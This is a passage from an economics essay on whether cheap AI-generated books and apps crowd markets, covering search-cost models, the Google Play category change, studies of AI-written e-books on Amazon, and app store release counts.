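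Kommers and colleagues mention uses of AI that fit their argument less well. Employees can turn out reports that they don't believe matter, and dictators can produce propaganda. These products serve the maker's wants, and the reader may be worse off for receiving them. Kommers and colleagues also concede that content doesn't have to be especially rewarding when it takes so little money or effort to make or find. A person may watch something just because it is available, so watching it is weak evidence that it was worth the time.

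A product can serve buyers badly even when it exactly matches a want of their own. Reimers and Waldfogel define quality as whatever induces people to buy, which is sensible for explaining sales but not very informative about how buyers feel afterwards. They also found that AI books get lower star ratings than human-written ones, so buyers were, on average, less pleased with them.

If the marsh guide's paths and tide times are invented and it is worth nothing, each birdwatcher who buys it wastes $6 and misses the $4 gain from buying the ordinary guide. Together the 20 birdwatchers lose $200, almost as much as the $240 they would gain from a good guide. Across many such towns, birdwatchers would still gain on average if fewer than about 55 percent of the guides were worthless. But a guide with only 20 possible readers may never get enough reviews for buyers to learn that it is worthless.

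## Do more products make the good ones harder to find?

The birdwatchers benefit from a marsh guide only if they can find it among the others on the list. Here c now stands for the cost of one look at a product, in time or money, and q for the share of products that suit a particular buyer. If the buyer looks at products in random order until one suits, the search takes 1/q looks on average and costs c/q. At 20 cents a look, a buyer spends $1 on average if one guide in five is suitable and $10 if one in 50 is.

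For a buyer who searches at random, a flood of new products makes good ones harder to find only if the new products are suitable less often than the older ones were. If a list of guides grows from 50 to 500 and the number of suitable guides grows from 10 to 100, the buyer searches about as long as before, but if only 10 are still suitable, the search takes about ten times as long.

The loss is also limited, because buyers stop looking when the search would cost more than they would gain. Someone who would gain $4 from a suitable guide gives up once the expected search cost, c/q, passes $4. At 20 cents a look, that happens when fewer than one guide in 20 is suitable. The buyer then loses the $4 gain and some author loses a $6 sale, but adding more unsuitable guides doesn't increase either loss. This limit applies only to quality that buyers can recognise by looking, and a guide with invented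 tide times looks as good as an accurate one.

### Buyers who settle for less

A buyer can also save time by being less choosy. Wolinsky (1986), in *True Monopolistic Competition as a Result of Imperfect Information*, analysed a market in which buyers must search to learn each product's price and how well it suits them. A buyer keeps looking until they find a product good enough that searching further isn't worth it. Chen and Zhang (2018), in *Entry and Welfare in Search Markets*, extended this kind of model to include products that don't suit the buyer at all.

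Suppose a suitable product is worth anything from 0 to 1 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. The buyer stops at any product worth at least a, where

*q(1 − a)²/2 = c.*

The left side is the average gain from one more look for someone who already has a product worth a. The table assumes that c is 0.02, there are many sellers, and copies cost nothing to make. Each seller then charges 1 − a, because a buyer who has found a good product would rather pay a little extra than start looking again.

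| | Every product suits | One in four suits |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value the buyer accepts (a) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average number of looks | 5 | 10 |
| Cost of looking | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average value of the product bought | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Price | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.6 | 0.2 |

When only a quarter of the products are suitable, the buyer searches twice as long, not four times as long, and settles for a slightly worse product. Sellers can double their prices because buyers are less willing to look elsewhere. Consumer surplus falls by 0.4. Half of that is waste from extra searching and a poorer fit, and the other half goes to sellers.

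The price stays at 1 − a no matter how many sellers there are, so it never falls to the cost of a copy, just as the $6 price of the town guides doesn't. Chen and Zhang report that Anderson and Renault (1999) studied a standard search market where buyers' tastes differ and found that more sellers always enter than is best for total welfare.

### When the newcomers are worse

Chen and Zhang also explain why cheaper creation might reduce the share of suitable products. In their model, would-be sellers know how likely their product is to suit a buyer, and they enter only if they expect sales to cover the cost of creating it. When that cost falls, people whose products are less likely to suit buyers also enter. Buyers gain from having more places to look (the search variety effect) but lose because each look is less likely to succeed (the search quality effect). The new sellers have no reason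 to consider either effect when deciding whether to enter.

In the model, consumer surplus is the chance that a buyer finds any suitable product, multiplied by the difference between the gain from a suitable product and c/q. As the creation cost K falls, more sellers enter. While there are few sellers, a newcomer is nearly as good as the rest, so buyers gain from entry. Once there are many, the latest newcomer is much worse than the average, so buyers lose. Consumer surplus therefore rises at first and then falls.

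Chen and Zhang give an example with three possible sellers, a search cost of 0.05 and products worth between 0 and 1 to a buyer. Consumer surplus is highest when creating a product costs 0.083. At that cost, sellers enter only if their product suits at least about half of all buyers. By their formulas, consumer surplus falls by half, from 0.044 at that cost to 0.022 when creation is free.

Total welfare rises, though, from 0.108 when creation costs 0.083 to 0.241 when it is free, because sellers save more than buyers lose. Unlike a creation cost, a platform fee only transfers money. By the same formulas, charging each entrant about 0.04 when creation is free would raise consumer surplus by about three-quarters and total welfare by about 4 percent.

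The harm depends on buyers not knowing in advance which sellers are better. If they knew, they would start with those, and the poor newcomers would do them no harm. The harm also depends on search costs. As these approach zero, the search quality effect vanishes and buyers almost always gain from more sellers entering the market.

### Messages that compete for attention

Sellers often look for buyers through advertisements, emails and recommendations. In *Information congestion*, Anderson and de Palma (2009) modelled what happens when people receive more messages than they are willing to read. Readers can't tell which messages are worthwhile before opening them, so they open some at random, and they open fewer if the average message is poor. Senders keep sending until the chance that a message is read, multiplied by the profit from a read message, no longer covers the cost of sending it.

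Each sender ignores that one more message makes people less likely to read the others. Anderson and de Palma compare attention to a common resource, like a pasture that anyone may graze. They count four losses from congestion: the cost of sending messages that nobody opens, the time spent reading unwanted ones, the benefit readers miss by not opening good ones, and the profit that the senders of those good messages lose. They note that nearly half of the four million tons of bulk mail delivered in the United States went to landfill or recycling unopened.

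In the model, when promotional messages become more expensive to send, the least profitable senders drop out, so the average message may improve and people may read more messages in total. Cheaper sending can have the reverse effect, with more messages sent and fewer read. But senders ignore what readers gain, so they can also send too few messages. The theory therefore doesn't imply that every rise in volume is harmful.

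### The rearrangement of Google Play

In *Variety-Based Congestion in Online Markets* (2024), the economist Daniel Ershov measured congestion among real products, using a change in Google Play, the Android app store. In March 2014, Google replaced the store's six game categories with 18, matching those in Apple's store. Before the change, someone looking for a card game like Uno had to browse past slot machines in "Card & Casino", and family games had no category. The categories for other apps didn't change, so Ershov could compare games with other apps before and after.

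Categories mattered because most people found apps by browsing. According to *Consumer Product Discovery Costs, Entry, Quality and Congestion in Online Markets* (Ershov, 2021), a draft of the study, 58 percent of Android users in one survey said they discovered apps through general browsing in the store, and the store's search was unreliable. The draft covers 2.6 million apps from 2012 to 2014. Google published only broad ranges for download counts, so Ershov estimated monthly downloads from the bestseller lists.

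The split of the "Card & Casino" category provided a test of whether crowding makes games harder to find. There were three times as many card games as casino games, so casino games were separated from more competing games when each type got its own category. Action games had likewise shared a category with three times as many arcade games. Downloads rose by about 30 percent for card and arcade games, and by between 70 and 120 percent for casino and action games. Few new games had appeared in those weeks, so buyers had roughly the same choice as before but could find games more easily. Across all games, 1 percent more apps in a category meant 0.65 percent fewer downloads for each app.

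Developers responded by making more games. Ershov reports that new games rose about 34 percent relative to other apps, but the estimate is a difference of 0.34 in logarithms, which equals a rise of about 40 percent. Within each type of game, the average rating of new games fell by 0.06 stars out of five. Ratings fell most among the worst games, which suggests that the change attracted more weak games rather than making good developers careless. Ershov found no measurable change in ratings when pooling all games.

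To find out whether users gained overall, Ershov estimated a model of app downloads in which an app becomes less attractive as its category fills up. The table gives the draft's results for an average American user.

| Effect | Cents per month |
|---|---|
| Category names became more informative | +1.6 |
| Each category had fewer apps in it | +2.5 |
| Developers released more games | +8.7 |
| The additional games crowded the categories | −3.7 |
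| The additional games were of lower quality | −0.6 |
| Total | +8.5 |

Crowding took away 3.7 of the 8.7 cents that users gained from greater variety, or roughly 40 percent, as in the published version. The draft's summary gives 50 percent because it also counts the lower quality of the new games. Other figures changed between versions too. *The Effect of Consumer Search Costs on Entry and Quality* (Ershov, 2016) put the rise in entry at 33 percent. *Product variety and congestion effects online* (2024), the American Economic Association's summary of the published study, puts the gain before congestion at nearly $70 million a year for all American users, while the draft's figures imply well over $100 million. In the draft, the additional games were still worth about 50 cents a year to each user after the losses.

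These results don't carry over directly to a flood of AI-made apps. The 8.7 cents comes from a nested logit model, which assigns some value even to near-copies. The draft's estimates also imply that users would lose slightly if a category doubled in size with apps exactly as appealing as those already in it, because on the model's scale the added variety would add 0.29 × ln 2 and the crowding would subtract 0.39 × ln 2. The games added in 2014 brought a net gain, presumably because they were more appealing than the average game in the store, which may have been old and forgotten. If the new apps were worse than average, the same model would show a clear loss.

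### Saving on creation, spending on promotion

When buyers can't look at everything, sellers compete to be seen. In the town described earlier, visitors spend $600 a year on identical guides. If each author's share of sales equals their share of total promotion spending, then with n authors, each spends 600(n − 1)/n² dollars on promotion, because beyond that another dollar brings in less than a dollar of sales. The table shows the outcome under free entry.

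| Cost of writing a guide | Authors | Total spent on writing | Total spent on promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | 2 | $300 | $300 |
| $1.50 | 20 | $30 | $570 |

Writing a guide becomes a hundred times cheaper, but the writers still spend $600 in total because they spend everything they save on promotion. The need to advertise also limits the number of guides to 20, compared with 400 when nobody had to advertise.

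Whether the $570 is wasted depends on what it pays for. If authors pay it to an online shop for a place at the top of the page, it is a transfer to the shop. If they spend it on afternoons of posting about identical guides, it is waste, like the estate agents' free pumpkins. But an advertisement that tells a birdwatcher about the marsh guide creates value, because it saves a search that might have taken time worth more than the guide's price.

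Promotion also burdens the people who see it. *Ad Clutter, Time Use, and Media Diversity* (Anderson and Peitz, 2023) models media funded by advertising. In the model, less popular outlets carry more advertisements because they bear little of the loss when audiences everywhere tire of ads. A new entrant adds variety but also clutter, and in some settings audiences end up worse off. Free apps funded by advertising could plausibly have the same effect.

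### A threshold that follows from an assumption

The congestion model in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* gives a buyer's gain from a product as

*θ × quality − price − β ln(1 + ηD),*

where θ is how much the buyer cares about quality, D is the volume of AI-made products, β is how much the clutter bothers buyers, and η sets the scale.

The paper finds that cheaper AI production lowers total welfare once β passes a threshold, but this follows almost immediately from the penalty it assumes. The penalty applies to every buyer, including those who buy only human-made work, and raising β can make it as large as one likes. The benefit of lower prices is limited, so a large enough β must outweigh it. The paper argues this briefly but doesn't calculate the threshold. In its argument, AI output also rises to its maximum while buyers leave the market, although makers would presumably produce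 less if fewer people were buying.

The paper then simulates a market with 1,000 buyers, 50 human creators and three AI systems. It sets β at 2.0, a value "calibrated to produce Inverted-U welfare", meaning welfare that rises and then falls as AI output grows. Because the fall is built into the simulation, it is not evidence that real markets reach a point beyond which more AI output lowers welfare. Even so, in the paper's main comparison, total welfare is 261 percent higher with AI than without it, as the share of people who buy anything rises from 14 to 48 percent.

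The model derives its other main result more fully. It assumes that AI makes products very cheaply but only up to a quality ceiling, which the simulation sets at 65 percent of the human level for creative quality. Human creators then can't earn a living just above the ceiling, because buyers won't pay enough for a slight improvement, so they must do much better work or leave the market. The size and position of this unprofitable range depend on the ceiling, though, and AI systems keep improving.

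Ershov's model also has a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of products, but Ershov estimated its size from downloads. A similar estimate for AI-made products would show whether β is large enough to matter. The logarithm is also an important assumption. It implies that once there are many AI-made products, each tenfold increase harms a buyer by the same amount, so the millionth product does far less harm than the thousandth.

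### Who does the looking

In the guide list, every buyer searches alone. Online shops can share the work among buyers by showing new products to some of them and moving the ones they like up the page. Suppose one book in 100 is a potential favourite, each look costs 20 cents, and 100 readers have to look at a book to tell whether it is good. Finding a favourite then takes 10,000 looks, which cost $2,000. If 10,000 people go on to read the book, that is 20 cents each, compared with $20 for a reader who searches alone. If the book has only 20 possible readers, it is $100 each. Ranking by popularity therefore works much better for finding hits than for finding books with few readers, such as marsh guides.

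Ranking can also shield people from most of a flood. On TikTok, where users upload about 34 million videos a day, an algorithm chooses what each viewer sees. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, worked out how a platform funded by advertising would design such an algorithm. The platform would give the weakest creators no viewers, so their videos would take up nobody's attention. But it would also recommend some videos that aren't worth the viewer's time, because an audience encourages their creators to put in more effort. Their improved videos then attract more viewers, so the platform can show more advertisements.

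The effort of choosing well also affects what people make. *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity* (Chujyo, Okada and colleagues, 2026) models creators who earn the same for every view, whether their work is good or bad. They gain from making good work only if some of the audience is selective. For example, if a reader gets through 20 books a year and gains $5 more from a good one than from a poor one, choosing carefully is worth at most $100 a year. If the time it takes is worth more than that, readers stop being selective, and good books disappear because making them no longer pays. As long as readers still get through 20 books a year, an increase in the number of books causes this collapse only if it makes careful choosing take too much time.

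An AI shopping assistant could make searching much cheaper. It can read hundreds of descriptions and reviews for the price of some computing and, unlike a bestseller list, it can look for something that suits one person. If the share of suitable products fell to a tenth of its old level but the cost of checking each product fell to a hundredth, finding a suitable one would cost a tenth of what it did before. The marsh guide would then be easier to find than before, provided that the assistant works for the buyer.

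Assistants could also let sellers pay for visibility. *Subsidizing Sequential Search* (Candelas, Immorlica and Lucier, 2026) analyses a market in which sellers offer to cover part of the cost of inspecting their products. A seller pays for every inspection but earns money only when the product suits the buyer. A seller whose product suits half of buyers can therefore afford to pay up to half the profit from a sale for each inspection, while one whose product suits one buyer in 50 can afford only a fiftieth. Because better sellers offer more, buyers do well to inspect the products with the largest payments first, and selling visibility in this market helps them find good products.

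No seller can cover more than the full cost of an inspection, and the best sellers all offer that much, so the payments don't distinguish among them. Candelas and colleagues then consider a platform where sellers buy "inspection tokens" that pay for an AI assistant's work. The platform earns most by pricing tokens low enough that more sellers offer the full amount, and assistants then inspect more products than is worthwhile. In the model, the platform and buyers gain at the sellers' expense.

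These results assume that every seller earns the same amount from a sale. Suppose instead that a $27 biography suits one buyer in ten, a $6 one suits one buyer in three, and copies cost nothing. The expensive book then earns an average of $2.70 per inspection and the cheaper one $2, so the seller of the expensive book can bid more to have the assistant inspect it, even though it is much less likely to suit the buyer.

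## What has AI done to the market for e-books?

Writers could sell books without a publisher long before AI could write them. Waldfogel and Reimers (2015), in *Storming the gatekeepers*, found that the number of self-published titles had grown by almost 300 percent since 2006 and overtaken the number from traditional publishers. Readers wanted many of these books. By 2013, according to Waldfogel and Reimers, self-published titles made up a tenth of bestseller listings and of estimated copies sold, and almost a third in romance.

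The growth also had a drawback. Hviid, Jacques and Izquierdo Sanchez (2016) warned in *From Publishers to Self-Publishing* that a possible over-supply was making it harder for readers to search for books. The market was therefore already crowded when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

### Ten million new e-books

The same two economists, Reimers and Waldfogel, have since measured what AI added. They counted new English-language e-books on Amazon by searching each of the store's 30 categories month by month, and drew a random sample of about 331,000 from the ten million released between 2020 and 2025. In their count, monthly releases tripled by late 2025. Amazon disputes growth on that scale, but a separate count also shows a jump. The Week's *When bots write books* reports that more than 4 million books were released in the United States in 2025, up 33 percent in a year. That count probably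 misses much of the Kindle growth, because self-published authors often don't register their books.

Nonfiction grew faster than romance, which Reimers and Waldfogel had expected to be the genre most open to AI, according to FlowingData. Travel had 9.1 times as many new titles in its busiest month of 2025 as in its busiest month of 2022. The ratio was 6.9 for sports and outdoors, 5.3 for self-help and 3.1 for romance, while education and teaching shrank slightly.

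Reimers and Waldfogel estimated how many of these books contained AI text by running 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 titles through Pangram, a commercial detector that does well in independent comparisons. They counted a book as an AI book unless Pangram classified its preview as entirely human. By that definition, the AI share was near zero through 2022, reached 30 percent during 2023 and passed 60 percent during 2025. For all of 2025, it was 52.7 percent of about 3.1 million releases, or about 1.6 million books.

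The growth in total releases supports the detector's estimates. If human authors had kept releasing as many books as in 2022 and AI accounted for all the growth, the AI share would have followed almost the same path as the share the detector found. The yearly totals imply that releases without detected AI stayed between about 1.2 and 1.5 million a year from 2022 to 2025.

### Worse on average, better in the middle

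Amazon doesn't publish sales, so Reimers and Waldfogel measured a book's readership by its number of customer ratings, adjusted for age because older books have had longer to collect them. In separate data on e-books with estimated sales, the correlation between ratings and sales seven months after release was about 0.6 on a logarithmic scale. That is good enough for comparing large groups of books but not for judging a single title.

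AI books received about 61 percent fewer ratings than human-written books released in the same category and month. Much of the gap comes from who uses AI. Authors whose first book appeared after 2022 used it in over 40 percent of their books, compared with about 10 percent for returning authors. Among returning authors, those who had been less successful before 2023 used it more. In comparisons of books by the same author, the AI books still did worse, by about 35 percent in 2023 and 29 percent in 2025. Authors' experience with AI didn't clearly explain the improvement, so Reimers and Waldfogel attribute it to better AI systems.

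The increase in new e-books lowered the average number of ratings per new book, but not the number that the top books received. A category whose releases doubled had about 35 percent fewer ratings per new book, compared with other categories. But books ranked below about 600th among that month's releases received more than twice as many ratings as books at the same rank would otherwise have received, while the top 200 received no more. Categories averaged about 8,500 new titles a month in 2025, so the top 200 were roughly the most-read 2 percent, and probably the books that most readers had heard of.

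The economist Andrey Fradkin, who works for Amazon, discussed the first version of this study in *The Economics of Book Slop*, an episode of the podcast Justified Posteriors. He objected that ratings measure demand more than quality. If more people want to read about travel, travel books get more ratings and authors write more of them, whether or not the books improve. Platforms also keep changing how they ask for ratings. Fradkin accepted that AI had caused the jump in the number of books, but he wanted to see an AI detector run on the top 2,000 before crediting AI with the rise in their ratings.

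The revised version addresses part of this. Its AI detection shows few AI books among the most-read titles of 2023 and many among those of 2025. AI books also have worse sales ranks than human-written ones, a check that doesn't depend on who leaves ratings. But Fradkin's objection still applies to the comparison between fast-growing and slow-growing categories. The comparison between AI and human-written books in the same category and month is more reliable.

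### What readers gained

To value the AI books, Reimers and Waldfogel treated the adjusted number of ratings as sales and used the nested logit model to infer how appealing each book was. They then removed the AI books and calculated how much readers would have gained from the rest. In this comparison, the AI books raised consumer surplus from new e-books by 0.44 percent in 2023, 3.26 percent in 2024 and 7.23 percent in 2025.

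In the model, consumer surplus is proportional to

*ln[1 + (Σe^(δ/(1−σ)))^(1−σ)],*

where δ is a book's appeal and σ is the setting for how easily readers swap one book for another. Each book's term in the sum is proportional to its sales, so deleting the AI books removes their share of sales, a, from the sum. As long as people buy only a small part of what they could buy, the gain from AI books is then close to

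*(1 − a)^−(1−σ) − 1.*

AI books were more than half of the new titles in 2025 but got only about 12 percent of the readership. That share is inferred from estimates that Reimers and Waldfogel published for three values of the model parameter σ, all of which fit a share of about 12 percent.

The setting σ also determines where the AI books' sales come from. The last two columns of the table follow from the model.

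| Setting σ | Rise in consumer surplus, 2025 | AI-book sales taken from that year's human-written books | Sales lost by human-written books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.8% | 24% | 3% |
| 0.443 | 7.2% | 43% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 3.2% | 74% | 9% |

The preferred value of 0.443 comes from the same economists' earlier work on book ratings, done before the surge in AI books. It is right for 2025 only if AI books differ from other books about as much as human-written books differed from each other. If AI books are closer to copies, the gain is nearer 3 percent than 7. Even the lowest figure may be too high if the logit formula overvalues near-copies, as its critics say.

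The 7.23 percent is a share of what readers gained from new e-books released that year, which is a small part of what they gain from all books. It also leaves out the time readers spend looking past books they don't want, the time and money that went into making the books, and the harm from bad advice. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog on economic research, calls the wider choice a modest gain to society if readers can easily ignore the poor books, but the study doesn't test whether they can. Travel, business, cookery, health and self-help, where people act on what they read, have some of the highest shares of AI books. The model counts a reader who follows a faulty diet plan as a buyer who got what they wanted.

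### Books multiply faster than sales

Authors see the same flood as *dilution*, a fall in sales or revenue per product because products multiply faster than spending. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, looked for it in self-published genre fiction, such as romance, fantasy and crime. One of the five biggest publishers gave them daily sales data covering about 95 percent of e-book copies sold. From these data they drew 14,419 titles released between January 2023 and March 2026. They obtained the complete books from authors, libraries and Amazon, and ran every chapter, not just a preview, through Pangram.

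| Share of the text that Pangram flagged as AI | Titles | Copies sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The last group's share of sales was smaller than its share of titles at every cutoff that Chakrabarty and colleagues tried. With the cutoff at 50 percent of the text, it made up 15 percent of titles and earned 7.1 percent of revenue. Most of these books sold little, but a few were hits. The highest-earning book brought in $643,000 from about 80,000 copies in a year.

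Books with over 25 percent AI text also rose through the rankings. By the second quarter of 2026 they made up about 20 percent of observed sales and 31 percent of the books newly entering the top 25 of their genre. This top 25 ranks only the books in the sample, all published in 2023 or later. The list that Amazon customers see also includes older bestsellers, so it may have changed much less.

Newspapers most often repeated the growth figures. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of books that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, but quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Rogelberg inferred that revenue per book had fallen. It had, but it would have fallen in this sample even without AI.

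The sample includes only books released since January 2023, so every book in the first quarter is new, and each later quarter adds older ones. Suppose authors release 1,000 books every quarter, and each book earns $100 in its first quarter and $10 in each quarter after that. In the first quarter, 1,000 books earn $100,000, and in the thirteenth, 13,000 books earn $220,000. The number of books has grown 13-fold and revenue only 2.2-fold, so revenue per book has dropped from $100 to about $17, even though the number of new releases per quarter and the earnings of each book have followed the same pattern throughout.

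The total catalogue would have grown 13-fold if releases had continued at a steady rate. It actually grew 38.3-fold. If the sample reflects the real timing of releases, authors released about three times as many books per quarter, on average, as in early 2023. But we can't infer the fall in revenue per book from these growth figures.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared books by their revenue from pre-orders and the first 90 days on sale, so that 2023 books had no advantage from having been on sale longer. On this measure, revenue per selling book fell between 2023 and 2025 in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight for books with no AI text. The second result matters more, because a flood of low-selling AI books would lower the overall average even if no human author earned less.

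Revenue per book fell for authors who avoided AI. Reimers and Waldfogel found that less successful authors were quicker to take up AI, which left the more successful ones in the group without it. This change in the group should, if anything, have raised its average revenue per book.

It is harder to show that AI caused the fall because, as Chakrabarty and colleagues say, their study compares genres and years without an experiment. They point to fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI text appeared latest and least, and where revenue per book rose 35 percent among books with no AI text. That suggests the decline elsewhere wasn't a general slump in reading. But this is one genre of eight, and it may have been in fashion. Also, in 2024, when AI books were already spreading, revenue per book rose for books with and without AI text, and it fell only afterwards. Dilution by AI is the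 most natural explanation for the pattern, but the evidence is far from proving it.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that books with no AI text held about 88 percent of top-25 places where AI was rarest and about 63 percent where it was most common. Part of this gap exists because the list has a fixed length, so any AI book that gets onto it pushes another book off, even if readers buy more books in total.

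### Books that readers borrow

Books with no AI text had a smaller lead over books with more than 25 percent AI text in genres where many titles are in Kindle Unlimited, a subscription that lets readers borrow from a large catalogue for a monthly fee. Compared with genres where fewer titles are in the programme, the lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in share of sales and 8.4 points smaller in share of revenue.

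Chakrabarty and colleagues explain that new AI books compete with other books for the same pool of borrowing. A subscriber also risks less on an unknown author, because trying a book costs no extra money and they can drop it after a few pages. A buyer who pays $8 for a book has more reason to check who wrote it.

The finding comes from ranking eight genres by their use of Kindle Unlimited and comparing the top of the list with the bottom, so it rests on only a few genres, which also differ in other ways. The sales data also don't separate borrowed copies from bought ones. If the counts include borrowed copies, multiplying them by the cover price overstates what readers spent on books in the programme. For these reasons, Chakrabarty and colleagues don't attribute the difference to Kindle Unlimited.

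### Why both studies can be right

The two studies' estimates of how common AI books are aren't directly comparable, because they count different things. Reimers and Waldfogel include every new title in every category and find that more than half of 2025 releases contain AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues leave out nonfiction, where AI is most common, and any title that never reached the top 1.5 million in Amazon's sales ranking. They also average over three years, including 2023, when AI text was rarer. The studies roughly agree on how much of the market AI books get. Reimers and Waldfogel find that AI books got about 12 percent of readership among all 2025 releases, and Chakrabarty and colleagues find that books with over 25 percent AI text got 12.1 percent of genre-fiction sales.

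They also measure different things, since consumer surplus is what buyers gain and dilution is what sellers lose on each title. The copied town guide and the walkers' guide diluted the first author's sales equally, but only the walkers' guide raised total welfare. A fall in revenue per book therefore doesn't show whether the new books are worth having.

Reimers and Waldfogel's own model implies some dilution. At their preferred setting, human-written books lose about 5 percent of their sales to AI books, while readers gain 7 percent. Authors' losses matter for copyright law, where Chakrabarty and colleagues expect their results to be used. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about training AI on books, Judge Chhabria said market dilution could decide whether such training is fair use, although the authors who sued had brought no evidence of it. A court considering fair use looks at the market for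 the authors' books and doesn't have to ask whether readers are better off.

Falling pay would also hurt readers if it led authors to stop writing, but so far it hasn't. Reimers and Waldfogel followed authors who started publishing between 2010 and 2022, in eight smaller subcategories such as economics and US travel. The number of books these authors released was steady until mid-2023 and then rose. But the study didn't measure income, and authors who earn less per book may write more books to make up for it. Some of the rise may also come from these authors using AI.

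Some authors may yet quit. The romance novelist Jess Michaels, who has published 117 novels since 1999, ten of them USA Today bestsellers, told The Week that sales had dropped drastically and that she was considering giving up. Newer authors may be at greater risk. Tuhin Chakrabarty told Rogelberg that a little-known author's book may not even appear among Amazon's related titles, because so many AI books match the same search terms. If this is common, the loss will appear slowly, as some new writers never establish careers.

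The text of the books gives a hint about whether the new ones add variety. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured the share of each bestseller made up of rare phrases of at least five words that appear in at most five books indexed by Google and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. The share was 45.0 percent for the 50 top-earning books with over 25 percent AI text and 37.7 percent for the 50 top earners with none. For novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes, it was 19.1 percent. AI bestsellers thus reuse more wording from existing books, which suggests a σ somewhat above 0.443. But the difference from other self-published bestsellers is modest, and a book can reuse phrases and still tell a new story.

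### How much wasted time would cancel the gain?

Neither study measured readers' search time, but we can roughly estimate how much would cancel out what readers gained. Several inputs to the calculation below are guesses.

Estimating the gain per AI title requires a dollar value for the surplus from a year's new e-books. Waldfogel and Reimers estimated that a fall of 10 to 15 percent in book prices was worth $2–3 billion a year to buyers, which implies that buyers were spending around $20 billion a year. If new e-books account for a tenth of that, or $2 billion, and readers get 50 cents of surplus for each dollar they spend, the surplus without AI books is $1 billion. A gain of 7.23 percent is then worth $72 million, or about $45 for each of the 1.6 million AI titles.

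If an hour of a reader's time is worth $15, the gain disappears once readers waste a total of three hours on the average AI title. The table gives the break-even hours under other assumptions. The bottom row is close to what the nested logit model would imply if authors set the most profitable prices and copies cost them nothing. Surplus would then be 1/(1 − σ), or about $1.80, for each dollar spent.

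| Surplus from new e-books without AI | Gain of 3.2% | Gain of 7.2% | Gain of 9.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 0.7 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.0 hours |
| $1 billion | 1.3 hours | 3.0 hours | 4.0 hours |
| $4 billion | 5.2 hours | 11.9 hours | 16.2 hours |

Three hours is about 2,100 glances of five seconds each, or six people who each give a book half an hour and then abandon it. Most AI titles probably waste far less time than this, because they rank so low that hardly anyone sees them. But a few hundred thousand titles that regularly turn up in search results could still raise the average to three hours. If one title in ten were seen by 21,000 shoppers for five seconds each, and the rest by nobody, readers would lose as much as they gained.

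The makers' time may matter more than the readers'. At $15 an hour and Bill Johns's fastest pace of five hours a book, writing a title costs $75, more than the $45 readers gain from it. Sellers' extra income would not close the gap. AI books cost about half as much as other books on average, so at the preferred setting human-written books lose almost as much revenue as AI books add. Sellers as a group take in only about 1 percent more, or some $12 per AI title.

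On these assumptions, the AI books of 2025 would have been a small net loss even if they had wasted none of their readers' time. But $15 an hour is too high a value for the time of a retired man who writes because he is bored, and five hours may be too long to allow for making a book. Reimers and Waldfogel mention a service that promises a finished book in under 30 minutes. At 30 minutes, the maker's time costs $7.50, and the average title could waste about three hours of readers' time before it did more harm than good.

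## What has AI done to the app stores?

By 2025, AI books had about an eighth of the readership of new e-books. New apps have multiplied too, but total use of new apps is no higher than it was before the surge.

### A second boom

The App Store has had a flood of new apps before. TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* reports an estimate by the firm Sensor Tower of 890,000 new apps in 2016. Releases then fell to about 420,000 in 2022. According to Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year*, categories had become crowded, new apps had become harder to discover, and aspiring developers had decided they were unlikely to succeed. This is how free entry should work, since people stop entering a market once they expect to lose money.

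| Period | New apps, Sensor Tower | New apps, Appfigures |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 890,000 | over 1 million |
| 2022 | 420,000 | 434,000 |
| 2023 | – | 424,000 |
| 2024 | about 460,000 | 448,000 |
| 2025 | about 600,000 | 557,000 |
| January–June 2026 | about 560,000 | – |

The two firms disagree about the size of the first boom and the year of the low point. Their 2025 figures may differ only because they cover different periods. Appfigures published its figure in early December, and if that figure counts releases up to then, the same pace would give about 600,000 for the full year.

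Sensor Tower's count for 2026 runs to the end of June. Another 330,000 releases in the second half would break the 2016 record, so 2026 has very probably broken it. Programmers didn't slow down in the autumn. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, counted 16.5 million public *commits*, or saved sets of code changes, that credited an AI tool in September 2026. That was almost 20 times as many as a year earlier, though part of the rise may come from more programmers leaving the credit line in.

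Sensor Tower estimates that App Store downloads, of old and new apps together, rose 3 percent in 2025 and 2 percent in the first half of 2026. Spending has grown faster. *App Store-Umsätze* (Schwarzenbach, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, worldwide revenue from apps other than games rose 14.6 percent to $24.4 billion, while revenue from games fell 4.5 percent to $19.2 billion. Generative AI apps were the main source of growth. AI has therefore brought money into the app stores, but much of it goes to AI assistants, and there is no sign that the hundreds of thousands of small apps people make with AI have earned much.

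AI is probably the main cause of the second boom, but not the only one. Appfigures also credits TikTok, where small developers can reach millions of users without paying for ads, and subscriptions, which let even small apps earn a steady income. But the timing points to AI. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) notes that releases surged at the end of 2025, just as Anthropic brought out Claude Opus 4.5, which was much better at programming.

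### From more code to more software

Demirer and colleagues studied how three generations of AI tools affected programmers' output. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, interactive agents write and edit code while the programmer supervises, and autonomous agents take on a whole task and return the result. They took their comparison group from a year earlier because programmers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

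People often take up a new tool just when they are getting busy, which would make any tool look effective. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro, a paid account, had no lasting effect on commits. After developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, their commits rose by a lasting 23 percent. Interactive AI agents raised commits by 109 percent, so busy periods can explain at most a small part of the gain.

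The gain shrinks at almost every step from writing code to releasing software.

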